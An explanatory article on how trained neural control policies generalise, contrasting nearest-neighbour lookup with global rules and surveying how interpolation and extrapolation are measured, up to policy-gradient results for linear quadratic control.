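# Local versus global generalisation in trained neural control policies

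## What separates a local response from a global rule

Local and global generalisation are two ways a trained controller can produce an action for a situation not included in its training. Local generalisation reuses what the controller learned for a similar training situation, while global generalisation applies a single relation between situation and action everywhere, even far from anything in the training. The distinction matters wherever neural networks control robots, simulated bodies or game characters, because these networks rarely encounter exactly the situations they trained on, and controllers that generalise locally and globally can behave alike for a long time before their actions differ.

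### States, policies and feedback

Control theory describes a system at one moment by its state, written x. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple car's state with three numbers, two for position and one for heading. The car is steered by an action, u, which consists of two numbers, forward speed and steering angle. If time runs in steps, the next state depends on the present state and the action: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where the function f is the system's dynamics.

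A policy, or controller, is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Today it is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical parameters that are adjusted during training. The agent may observe only part of the state. For example, a camera image shows where a mug is but not how heavy it is.

A controller can run in open loop, playing a fixed sequence of actions, or in closed loop, observing the result of each action and responding to it. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that closed loop is preferable because a precomputed action doesn't change to bring the robot back when a disturbance pushes it off its planned path. Many robot policies mix the two. In Park and Levine's experiments in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), a simulated arm running at 50 steps a second plays 25 actions,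 half a second of motion, before the next observation.

Replaying a successful run is a quick check for one crude kind of memorisation. *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that steers a droplet along an L-shaped path. The experimenters recorded the motor commands from a successful run of 404 steps and played them back without camera feedback. The droplet followed the first straight stretch closely, then stopped at the corner, so the policy was using feedback and had not merely stored a sequence of commands. This does not show whether it had learned a global rule or a set of local responses, because a lookup table also uses feedback when it takes the present state and returns the action stored for it.

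Most policies come from reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores how well things went), and adjusts the policy to get more of it. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The most direct form, behaviour cloning, fits a network to recorded pairs of observation and action. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the demonstrator can also be a slow planning program, which engineers train a network to copy because the network computes its answer much faster.

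Unseen states are hard to avoid in behaviour cloning because a policy's own small mistakes can take it outside its training data, even when nothing in the room has changed. A slightly misaligned grasp produces a view that no demonstration contains. The policy may respond a little worse to that view, and the next view is then even less like the demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in closed loop.

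### Lookup and rule

A local response is an action determined by the training examples nearest to the current state. The simplest version is the nearest-neighbour policy, which keeps every training pair, finds the stored state closest to the present one and returns its action. A gentler version takes several neighbours and averages their actions, giving closer ones more weight. VINN, a method from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (2021), does this with camera images. An encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers e, and the action is then, in the form that *DiffClone* (2024) gives,

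â = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖e − eᵢ‖²),

where aᵢ is the action stored with neighbour i and ‖e − eᵢ‖ is that neighbour's distance from the current image. The weight falls off steeply with distance. Put all of it on the closest example and the nearest-neighbour policy returns.

Lookup also works for reinforcement learning. The agent in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) is a growing table that stores how much reward followed each action in each state. It picks the action with the highest stored value. In a state it has never visited, it averages the values of the nearest stored states.

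A global rule is one relation between state and action that the policy applies across the state space, including far from its training data. The relation need not be correct. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction in human learning, between generalising from remembered examples and generalising by rule. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted psychologists' experiments to machines and found that standard neural networks tended to categorise items by generalising from remembered examples. Although the study tested categorisation, not control, its result is a reason not to assume that a network has learned a rule just because it could represent one.

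Some researchers use "global" more loosely. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy global if it compresses the demonstrations into a single fitted function, as every ordinary neural network policy does. The stricter sense depends on how that function behaves. A network with no lookup table can still respond locally, returning over large regions roughly what its nearest training examples contained.

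### One lookup policy in two systems

Suppose two systems each have a single number x as their state, and a policy must choose the input u that brings x to 0. In system 1 the next state is x + u, so the right rule is u = −x, which reaches 0 in one step. In system 2 the next state is 2x + u, so the right rule is u = −2x.

Each system now gets a lookup policy that stores the right action at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and, in every state, applies the action stored for the nearest of these points. The stored actions are 0, −1, −2 and −3 for system 1, and 0, −2, −4 and −6 for system 2. Both systems start at x = 10, where each policy applies the action stored for x = 3.

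In system 1, the lookup repeatedly pushes by −3, and the state goes from 10 to 7, 4, 1 and 0. It succeeds, but three steps later than the rule would have. In system 2, it pushes by −6, and the state goes from 10 to 14, 22, 38 and 70 and keeps growing.

The lookup's first action is far too weak in both systems. It gives −3 where the rule gives −10 in System 1, and −6 where the rule gives −20 in System 2. System 1's state stays the same without a push, so even a weak push in the right direction makes progress, and the policy can push again at the next step. System 2's state doubles at every step without a push, so a push must be larger in magnitude than x to reduce it. Averaging over neighbours would not fix the lookup, because a weighted average of stored actions cannot exceed the largest of them in magnitude, which is −6 in this table.

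In system 2, the boundary of the failure is exactly 6, because above 3 the lookup turns x into 2x − 6, which doubles the state's distance from 6. A start at 6 stays there. A start at 5 runs 5, 4, 2, 0 and succeeds, although 5 lies outside the training range. Testing only 4 and 5 would suggest that the policy copes with new states. But a start at 0.3, between two stored states, runs 0.3, 0.6, −0.8, −1.6, −3.2 and escapes downwards. In system 1, the same start stays at 0.3. Whether a new state lies among the training states or beyond them therefore does not by itself determine whether a lookup will fail, and for states with hundreds of dimensions, even "among" needs a careful definition.

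Success on the training states does not show whether a lookup or a rule produced it. Both return identical actions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so any score computed from those states is identical too. Success on new states is better evidence, but feedback can let a lookup succeed there as well. In system 1, both policies reach the goal from x = 10, although the lookup's action at that state is −3 and the rule's is −10. A test therefore has to examine actions as well as success.

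Park and Levine show that this is a practical problem. They built a simulated benchmark with a scripted demonstrator that can make a new plan from any state, which provides a correct action for comparison wherever the policy ends up. They then trained policies on inputs that carried the same information and differed only in how the numbers were scaled. Training and validation errors were almost the same across policies, but success rates differed substantially, so policies with matching training scores can generalise differently. On a task of moving a single disk, they also compared the policies' actions with the demonstrator's at states reached during testing, and the gap tracked success better than validation error did. This measure is imperfect because it penalises good actions that differ from the demonstrator's, and there is usually no such demonstrator for a physical robot. It also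 cannot show whether a given policy is a lookup.

A system in which disturbances die out by themselves can make a policy look better than it is, even more than system 1 does. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, simulated such a system and compared several learned policies with no control at all. Applying no control produced larger errors than every learned policy at first but smaller ones in the long run, so a good final state in such a system is weak evidence of a policy's skill.

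Even for systems of this stable kind, their theory includes cases where any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to the error achievable on the demonstrations. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and demonstrations too limited to show which system the learner faces. Copying the expert closely then risks destabilising the system. If the dynamics may be unstable, as in system 2, no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Demonstrations that cover the states widely enough prevent it.

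### A rule can be the wrong rule

A policy that fails in a new state was not necessarily a lookup. Suppose that training in system 1 produced the rule u = −|x|, which pushes downwards by the size of x whether x is positive or negative. This rule is perfect on the four training states.

| State in system 1 | Intended rule, u = −x | Nearest-entry lookup | Unintended rule, u = −\|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|
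| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | −10 | −3 | −10 |
| −5 | +5 | 0 | −5 |

At x = 10, the unintended rule works as well as the intended one and appears to generalise well. At x = −5, it drives the state to −10, then −20. The lookup also fails from −5, but there the state stays put, because the nearest entry is the one for 0 and the lookup takes no action. A success rate would count both as failures. Examining the actions and testing states on both sides of the training range distinguishes the unintended rule from the lookup.

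Trained policies may acquire rules of this sort. Park and Levine gave some of their policies recent states as well as the present one. These policies fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse. One explanation is that the network learns to repeat its previous action, since consecutive actions in smooth demonstrations are nearly always similar. This rule is global because it applies in every state, but it is useless for correcting a mistake. Park and Levine don't settle on this explanation, because a policy with more inputs can also encounter unfamiliar input in more ways. A better-known example of an unintended rule comes from the video game CoinRun.

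### Policies in between

Most real policies can fall between a purely local response and a fully global rule. The robot hand controllers in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2016) each use a formula, a linear correction based on the measured state, that works well only near the motion it was fitted to. To cover more starting positions, Kumar and colleagues either switched to the controller whose training start was nearest or trained one network to imitate all the controllers. Nearest-neighbour switching succeeded more often, but it also received the object's position from motion capture, while the network used only touch and joint sensors. The comparison therefore does not show that local methods generalise better.

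Pfeifer and colleagues deliberately built a hybrid policy that retrieves the nearest demonstrations, gives a network each neighbour's state, its action, and its state minus the current one, and averages the actions the network proposes. In system 2 at x = 10, the nearest entry is state 3 with action −6, and the difference is 3 − 10 = −7. A network that had learned to add twice the difference to the neighbour's action would return −6 − 14 = −20, which is the action given by the global rule. A policy can therefore use stored examples at every step and still follow a rule, provided its correction remains accurate over distances longer than those in training.

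On a simulated one-legged hopper, copying the nearest action scored about 712 points, a distance-weighted method 1,704, an ordinary cloned network 2,314 and the hybrid 3,546. The order changed on the two-legged HalfCheetah, where the distance-weighted method beat the ordinary network, 1,946 to 1,063.

Researchers disagree about how much networks with no explicit table still rely on lookup. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that diffusion policies, a popular family of robot policies, essentially memorise a table of actions. Park and Levine offer a related hypothesis for why their policies often improved while overfitting, as error on held-out data rose. They suggest that a policy that sticks closely to the nearest demonstration may drift less, but they leave measuring this to later work.

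Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested the simplest version of the idea by running a nearest-neighbour policy on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that demands high precision. It succeeded at most 12% of the time, whatever length of action sequence they tried. Networks trained by plain regression averaged 58%, and networks that generate actions from noise averaged 78%. They acknowledge that lookup might suffice for easier tasks. The result is strong evidence against lookup by distance in the raw state, but weaker evidence against lookup by a similarity measure the network has learned, which is the version Park and Levine have in mind.

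The distinction affects how to predict a policy's behaviour and how to improve it. If the policy is a lookup, the nearest training example predicts what it will do in a new state, and it can be improved by collecting examples from the states where it will have to work. In system 2, such a policy pushes by 6 at x = 10 and still pushes by 6 at x = 1,000. If the policy follows a rule, the rule predicts its behaviour. A thousand more demonstrations between 0 and 3 may then change nothing, while a single one at −5 would distinguish −x from −|x|.

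## How interpolation and extrapolation are measured

In systems 1 and 2 the state is a single number, so "among the training states" can only mean between the smallest and largest training values. When a state or an environment takes several numbers to describe, researchers define interpolation in different ways, so the same test can count as interpolation under one definition and extrapolation under another.

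### Three definitions applied to one example

An example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the disagreement. A policy trains in simulated environments that differ in friction and gravity. In some, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the rest, gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1, so the policy never trains with both below 1.

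Under the range definition, a test environment counts as interpolation if its friction and gravity each lie within the range of values used in training.

The hull definition takes the parameters together. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, that is, every point

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1.

The convex hull of a set of points on a flat graph is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Here the hull is a triangle, and an environment within both the friction and gravity ranges is inside it only if its friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5.

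A distance measure has no boundary. It gives the distance from the test environment to the nearest training environment.

| Friction, gravity | Within both ranges? | Inside the hull? | Distance to nearest training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | yes | yes | 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | yes | no | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | yes | no | 0.5 |
| 1.05, 1 | no | no | 0.05 |

Only the last environment is outside a training range, yet it is the closest to training. Kirk and colleagues use "combinatorial interpolation" for new combinations of familiar values, but they define it by the hull. Two of their examples, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), fall outside the hull, so they too mix the definitions.

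### Ranges of environment parameters

Early studies of generalisation in reinforcement learning each used their own tasks and protocol. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a common test from six simulated tasks. Four are classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum and holding a single pendulum upright. In the other two, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper must walk 20 metres. The test varies physical parameters such as mass, length, force and friction.

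Each task comes in three versions. In version D (deterministic), every parameter keeps its default value. In version R (random), each episode draws every parameter from an interval around the default. In version E (extreme), every parameter comes from just above or just below its R interval. HalfCheetah's friction, for example, is 0.8 in D, between 0.5 and 1.1 in R, and either between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in E. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E.

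They trained policies on each version for 15,000 episodes, tested them on every version for 1,000, and recorded the percentage of episodes that reached the goal. If RE stands for training on R and testing on E, their three scores are

- default = DD
- interpolation = RR
- extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

The extrapolation score is a geometric mean, so it is zero if a policy fails completely in any of the three tests. Testing on the R environments measures interpolation for a policy trained on R and extrapolation for a policy trained on D.

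| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |

These are averages over the six tasks. A2C and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes that went worst, and RL² gives the policy a memory so it can adapt to its current environment. The main finding was that ordinary training on varied environments mostly generalised better than the two specialised methods. EPOpt with PPO was an exception, but only on the three tasks with continuous actions. EPOpt with A2C mostly failed to learn.

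The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Hopper, PPO scored 86 by default, 40 on interpolation and 10 on extrapolation. On the car task, it scored higher on extrapolation (90) than on interpolation (84). Packer and colleagues traced this to the E version, where many settings combine a light car with a strong push, which makes the hill easy. An environment outside the training range is therefore not always harder. They also trained and tested policies on E, which would help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, but none of the three scores uses that result.

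A parameter-range test also differs from a test in unfamiliar states because it changes which state follows a given state and action. Suppose the next state is ax + u, where a was 1 in system 1 and 2 in system 2, and the policy observes x but not a. The policy u = −1.1x makes the next state (a − 1.1)x, which is closer to 0 than x only if a is between 0.1 and 2.1. At a = 2.2 the policy fails from every state except 0, including the states it trained on. It still applies one global rule in every state, so failing a parameter-range test does not show that a policy is a lookup.

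### Later parameter tests

Some of the original ranking came from how well each method had been tuned. In the 2018 study, an A2C policy with a recurrent network, which carries memory across steps, had a success rate of about 1% on Hopper extrapolation. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) reports about 30% for a recurrent policy with a different learning algorithm and better settings, against 21% for EPOpt with PPO, the best of the original methods. Training the recurrent policy on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 raised its extrapolation success from 29% to 42%. The gap between the two kinds of test remained, since the policy with 30% success on extrapolation had 76% on interpolation.

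Newer tests also distinguish more kinds of environment. Version E changes every parameter at once, so it doesn't test environments where only one is unusual. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) adds a "mixed" test with one parameter inside its training range and one outside. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) reports separate scores for training, in-range and out-of-range environments, and includes tasks with inverted actuators. If the push in system 1 were inverted in this way, the right rule would change from u = −x to u = x, and a policy that averaged the two would always output u = 0.

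Other researchers try to widen the region that training covers. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a linear approximation of how dynamics and rewards change near one training environment to generate artificial experience from neighbouring environments. The approximation is local, so it suits environments that change smoothly with their parameters.

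### The convex hull in high dimensions

The hull definition works poorly when the input has many numbers, as a camera image does. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the training data. A point is outside the hull if, in even one direction, it is more extreme than every training point. With hundreds of dimensions, there are so many directions that a new point nearly always lies beyond the training data in at least one of them, even if it comes from the same source.

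A theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball gives the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points. As d grows, this chance tends to 1 if the number of training points stays above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it stays below. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

Real data behaved similarly. Balestriero and colleagues described a million training images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using features from a pretrained network. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of test images fell inside the training hull, compared with 26% for 20 features and 1% for 30. Since networks classify such images well, they concluded that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a network will generalise. For a robot policy that works from images, nearly every frame would be extrapolation in this sense, whether the robot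 succeeds or fails.

The main reply is that a few underlying variables, such as an object's position, matter more than the raw input. Suppose a policy is trained on demonstrations with a mug at the left and right ends of a shelf, then tested with the mug in the middle. The middle is the average of the two training positions, so the test is interpolation in position. But the average of the two camera images shows two half-transparent mugs, while the test image shows one solid mug in the middle, so the same test is extrapolation in pixels.

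Bonnasse-Gahot tested this reply on image classifiers in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022). He took the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer and trained a second network to compress and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

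Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They showed that data generated by a single variable can still need exponentially many points for interpolation if it follows a curve that bends through many dimensions. They also warned that compression can create the appearance of interpolation. No corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but when they used eight standard methods to plot the corners of high-dimensional cubes in two dimensions, the plots no longer showed this. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his compressed space keeps what the classifier needs, but not that lying between other points in that space corresponds to anything simple in the world.

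In robotics, the relevant variables are often known in advance. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained policies to pick up a ball and used camera recordings to recover where the ball lay in every training and test episode. Nine of the ten test placements were inside the area spanned by the training placements, so failures at those nine cannot be blamed on positions outside it. But whether a placement was inside that area also cannot explain why some of the nine went better than others.

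### Distance to the nearest training point

Distance to the nearest training point can distinguish between points that are all inside the hull. Cowling found that, with only 12 demonstrations, success tended to fall as the ball lay further from its nearest training placement (rank correlation −0.63). This is weak evidence because it comes from ten placements (p = 0.053), and the correlation disappeared with 200 demonstrations. Bonnasse-Gahot found a clearer pattern in his classifiers. When he compressed each image to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors more reliably than hull membership did.

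The choice of units can change which training point is nearest to a new state. Suppose the training data contain state A, with position 0 m and velocity 1 m/s, and state B, with position 0.5 m and velocity 0 m/s. For a new state at 0.1 m and 0.4 m/s, B is nearer. If position is measured in centimetres and velocity stays in m/s, A is nearer. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) makes distances easier to interpret by dividing them by the average distance between two training observations, so a value of 1 means two points are as far apart as an average training pair.

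Another option is to measure distance using only the variables that matter for the task. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) measures how far the gripper's position relative to the target object is from the nearest such position in the demonstrations. The result is in millimetres and easy to interpret, but it leaves out the gripper's orientation, so a gripper in a familiar position at an unfamiliar angle would count as close to the training data.

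Measuring distance in the network's own features avoids choosing the variables by hand. *FreeSpeed* (2026) averages the distance from a new observation to its five nearest training observations, using the features that the policy receives. It computes the same average for each training observation to show what distance is normal. *BEACON* (2026) recalculates such distances during training, because the features change as the policy learns. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) retrieves the nearest training examples in feature space, then uses a vision-language model to judge what kind of generalisation the new task requires.

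Feature distance is the natural measure for testing whether a policy responds locally, since two states with the same features get the same response. But features can discard differences that matter. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built lookup policies from the features of vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies based on pretrained vision and language models. Training one of these models, π₀, on the benchmark's demonstrations cut the lookup's success from 87% to 18%. The nearest neighbours still came from the right task, but more often from the wrong moment in it.

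Some cases need specialised measures, such as whether a game agent could reach a given state, how well a linear controller handles starting states missing from training, or how closely a robot's path matches a demonstration.

### Training at the centre and testing at the edge

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses a design meant to make interpolation difficult. The agents it studies adapt to a new task by using their record of earlier attempts as input, without changing the network's parameters. Earlier studies often tested such agents by hiding a goal on a grid and using different goal squares for training and testing. Moeini and colleagues object that success on these tests may require only interpolation. If training goals occupy the black squares of a chessboard and test goals the white ones, every test goal is new, but each is one step from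 a training goal. All but the two white corner squares are also inside the hull of the black squares.

Their own design puts training goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map, where the agent starts, and test goals and obstacles mostly near the edge. For a square at distance d from the centre, the probabilities of an obstacle are

P_train ∝ e^(−αd) and P_test ∝ e^(αd),

and goals follow the same pattern. A larger α separates the two more sharply. At α = 1, a square one step from the centre is about 20 times as likely as one four steps away in training, and about 20 times less likely in testing.

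The agent could not see the goal or the obstacles, so it had to find them by moving around. Over repeated attempts at the edge tasks, the new method collected more reward and hit fewer obstacles. A competing method, trained to imitate the learning histories of other agents, also improved on the simple grid, but more slowly.

Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions separate completely only as α goes to infinity. At any finite α, a training goal can occasionally land in a corner, and if goals land in all four corners, every edge square is inside the hull of the training goals. The test is then interpolation by the hull definition, even though edge goals were rare in training. This test is better evidence of generalisation than the chessboard, but it measures performance on rare cases as well as new ones.

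### A checklist for transfer tests

- What varied? It may be the dynamics, the starting state, the appearance or the task, and sometimes more than one. Cowling recorded demonstrations at roughly 500 lux but tested the robot at 117 to 394 lux, so the tests combined new ball positions with dimmer light.

- Over what range, and in which variables? The ends of a range do not show how densely training covered it. A held-out speed halfway between two training speeds that differ by 0.1 is a much easier test than one in the middle of a wide gap.

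- Against what baseline? A lookup policy with the same demonstrations shows how much success requires no rule. Grachev and colleagues reached 91.7% this way on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, so a score of 90% there is poor evidence of a global rule. On the high-precision Tool-Hang task, where Pan and colleagues got at most 12% from lookup, the same score would mean much more. A policy trained directly in the test conditions is a second useful baseline, because it shows how hard those conditions are.

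- Did the researchers score actions or only success, and in which states? Action errors on held-out demonstrations can mislead. The policy with the lowest such error in Cowling's study succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, mostly because the arm never left its resting position, a failure that no demonstration contains. Grachev and colleagues instead compared actions in the states that the models themselves reached. For five of the eight models they compared, the actions were closer to the lookup's prediction than the actions in held-out human demonstrations were.

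## Linear control trained on a few starting states

For linear systems, a formula gives the correct action in every state, so researchers can calculate exactly how wrong a trained controller is in states it did not reach in training. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, used such systems to study controllers trained from only a few starting states. They found that how well a controller works from other starting states depends on which states the system reaches during training.

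### The linear quadratic regulator

A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem asks for the cheapest way to bring a linear system to zero. The state x is a list of D numbers, and it changes according to

xₕ₊₁ = Axₕ + Buₕ,

where h counts time steps. A and B are matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A describes how the state changes when the controller does nothing, and B describes the effect of the action u. The cost over a horizon of H steps is

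Σ (xₕᵀQxₕ + uₕᵀRuₕ), summed from h = 0 to H.

The first term penalises distance from zero, the second penalises effort, and the matrices Q and R set the weights. Systems 1 and 2 are the smallest examples, with D = 1, B = 1, and A equal to 1 or 2.

The best controller is linear, meaning that u = Kx for some matrix K. This follows from working backwards from the last decision. The remaining cost is quadratic in the state and the action, so setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation for the best action. Substituting that action leaves a cost that is again quadratic in the state, so the same argument applies one step earlier. With a finite horizon, K may have to change from step to step. In the infinite-horizon problem, and in the version that Razin and colleagues study, one K is enough. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) gives the standard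 form of this result, in which the optimal controller is also unique.

A linear controller applies the same matrix K to every state, so it is a global rule whatever K is and cannot be a lookup table. If it fails in a new state, training has produced the wrong rule, just as u = −|x| is the wrong rule in system 1.

### Many rules with a perfect training score

Training selects a single rule only if the training cost rules out the others. Razin and colleagues chose a setting where it doesn't. Actions are free (R = 0), the controller can push the state in any direction (B is invertible), and the training starts, a set S, do not span the state space. The span of a set of states contains everything that sums of their multiples can produce. In the main results Q is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, and B only rotates or reflects. The training cost is then

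J(K; S) = average over x₀ in S of Σ ‖(A + BK)ʰx₀‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x and the inner sum again runs from h = 0 to H. The matrix A + BK takes each state to the next one under the controller. No controller can change the first term, ‖x₀‖², so the lowest cost requires every later state to be zero. That happens exactly when Kx₀ = −B⁻¹Ax₀ for every training start.

In system 2, K is one number, and any nonzero start determines it, so a linear controller that is perfect from x = 1 is also perfect from x = 1,000. With two-number states, K has four entries. Training from e₁ = (1, 0) alone determines the two that set the action for e₁. The other two set the action for e₂ = (0, 1) and can take any values without changing the lowest training cost, so infinitely many controllers have a perfect training score. These controllers are also perfect from the distant start (1000,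 0), but they can go wrong from (1, 0.1), which is much closer to e₁.

Theoretical work on LQR usually makes assumptions that exclude training on only a few starting states. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025), for example, requires starting states that vary in every direction.

Whether actions are penalised also matters. Without a penalty, the best controller reaches zero in one step, so its trajectory contains only the starting state and zero. With a penalty, the best controller may take longer and pass through more of the space. Razin and colleagues give an example in which A moves each axis to the next one, and the best action cancels only about 62% of that movement. The remaining movement carries the state through every axis, so only one K is optimal from e₁. But if A is the identity, the state never leaves the first axis, and infinitely many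 controllers remain optimal even when actions are penalised.

### Measuring the error in unseen directions

Let U be a set of perpendicular, unit-length states that together cover every direction perpendicular to the training starts. If training uses only e₁ in two dimensions, U contains just e₂. Razin and colleagues define two measures of extrapolation, both of which are better when lower:

- The optimality measure is E_opt(K) = average over x₀ in U of ‖(A + BK)x₀‖². It is the squared error left after one action.
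- The cost measure is E_cost(K) = J(K; U) − J*(U), where J* is the lowest possible cost. It counts the consequences over the whole horizon.

Among controllers with a perfect training score, only the one that acts correctly in every direction scores zero on either measure.

The baseline controller, K_no-ext, acts correctly from the starting states used in training and takes no action in any state in U. A trained controller's score divided by the baseline's is 1 if the controller does not extrapolate and 0 if it extrapolates perfectly.

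### Updates come from visited states

The training method is policy gradient. It starts with K = 0 and repeatedly applies

K ← K − η∇J(K; S),

where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇J gives the rate at which the cost rises with each entry of K. Razin and colleagues calculate this gradient exactly from known dynamics, whereas reinforcement learning often has to estimate it from trial runs.

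For a single training start, the gradient is

∇J = Σ Mₕxₕxₕᵀ, summed from h = 0 to H − 1,

with Mₕ = 2Bᵀ Σ [(A + BK)ˢ⁻¹]ᵀ(A + BK)ˢ, summed from s = 1 to H − h.

The matrix Mₕ describes how the action at step h affects the cost of all later states. With several starting states, the gradient is the average of such sums.

Suppose a direction v is perpendicular to every state visited in training. Then xₕᵀv = 0 for every visited state, so ∇J v = 0 and no update changes Kv. Since K started at zero, Kv stays zero, and the controller takes no action along v even if the correct action there is large.

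An update tends to reduce the error in directions that training visits. A poor controller is useful because its mistakes carry the system away from the training set's starting states and into new directions. Once the controller is perfect from those starting states, it brings the state to zero in one step and the updates stop.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose D = 2, H = 2, B is the identity, A swaps the two coordinates, and e₁ is the only starting state used in training. With K = 0, the state goes from e₁ to e₂ and back to e₁. The cost is 3, while the minimum is 1.

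The action at e₁ affects two later states and the action at e₂ affects only one, so their gradient entries are 4 and 2. One step at learning rate 1/4 gives a K with rows (0, −0.5) and (−1, 0), so A + BK has rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). This sends e₁ to zero, and training is finished. The trained policy sends e₂, which was never a starting state, to (0.5, 0), a squared error of 0.25. The baseline sends e₂ to (1, 0), a squared error of 1.

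A longer horizon helps because it shrinks the difference between the two actions. At H = 8, the system visits e₁ at steps 0, 2, 4 and 6, where its actions affect 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 later states in total. It visits e₂ at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7, where its actions affect 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 16. A gradient step with learning rate 1/40 corrects the action at e₁ completely and the action at e₂ by 16/20, leaving an error of 0.2 at e₂, or 0.04 when squared.

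If A is instead the identity, an uncontrolled state stays where it is, so training from e₁ never visits e₂. When H = 2, one training step at learning rate 1/6 produces a controller that sends e₁ to zero but leaves e₂ unchanged, with an error of 1. More training steps, a longer horizon or a different learning rate would not change the error at e₂.

| System | Horizon | States visited from e₁ before the first update | Squared error on e₂ | Baseline |
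|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swaps the axes | 2 | e₁ and e₂ | 0.25 | 1 |
| A swaps the axes | 8 | e₁ and e₂ | 0.04 | 1 |
| A is the identity | any | e₁ only | 1 | 1 |

The results for the swap also depend on the learning rate. Let p be the fraction of e₁ that the controller fails to cancel, and q the same fraction for e₂. At H = 2 the training cost is 1 + p² + p²q². Gradient descent with very small steps from p = q = 1 ends at p = 0 with q² ≈ 0.57, more than twice the error that the single large step leaves. As the controller improves at e₁, it sends a smaller state towards e₂, so the training signal at e₂ fades before the controller learns the right action there.

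### What holds in general

Proposition 1 of Razin and colleagues generalises the identity example. If training visits only states in the span of S, then E_opt(K) = E_opt(K_no-ext) after every update, so there is no extrapolation by this measure. They prove that such systems exist. When A and B are both the identity, training stays within the span of S for any choice of S. If S does not span the space, E_opt stays at 1 and E_cost at H after every update, so there is no extrapolation at all.

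Proposition 2 generalises the swap to D dimensions. A sends e₁ to e₂, e₂ to e₃ and so on, with the last axis returning to e₁. Training starts from e₁, H is a multiple of D, and the learning rate is 1/(H²/D + H). One step then minimises the training cost, and for both measures

E(K) / E(K_no-ext) ≤ 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)².

This bound falls to zero as the horizon H grows. When D = 5 and H = 5, the bound is 0.64 and the exact ratio for the optimality measure is 0.30. In practice, though, long horizons can make training unstable. In tests with D = 5, which included random systems, Razin and colleagues could not train controllers consistently when H was much larger than 8.

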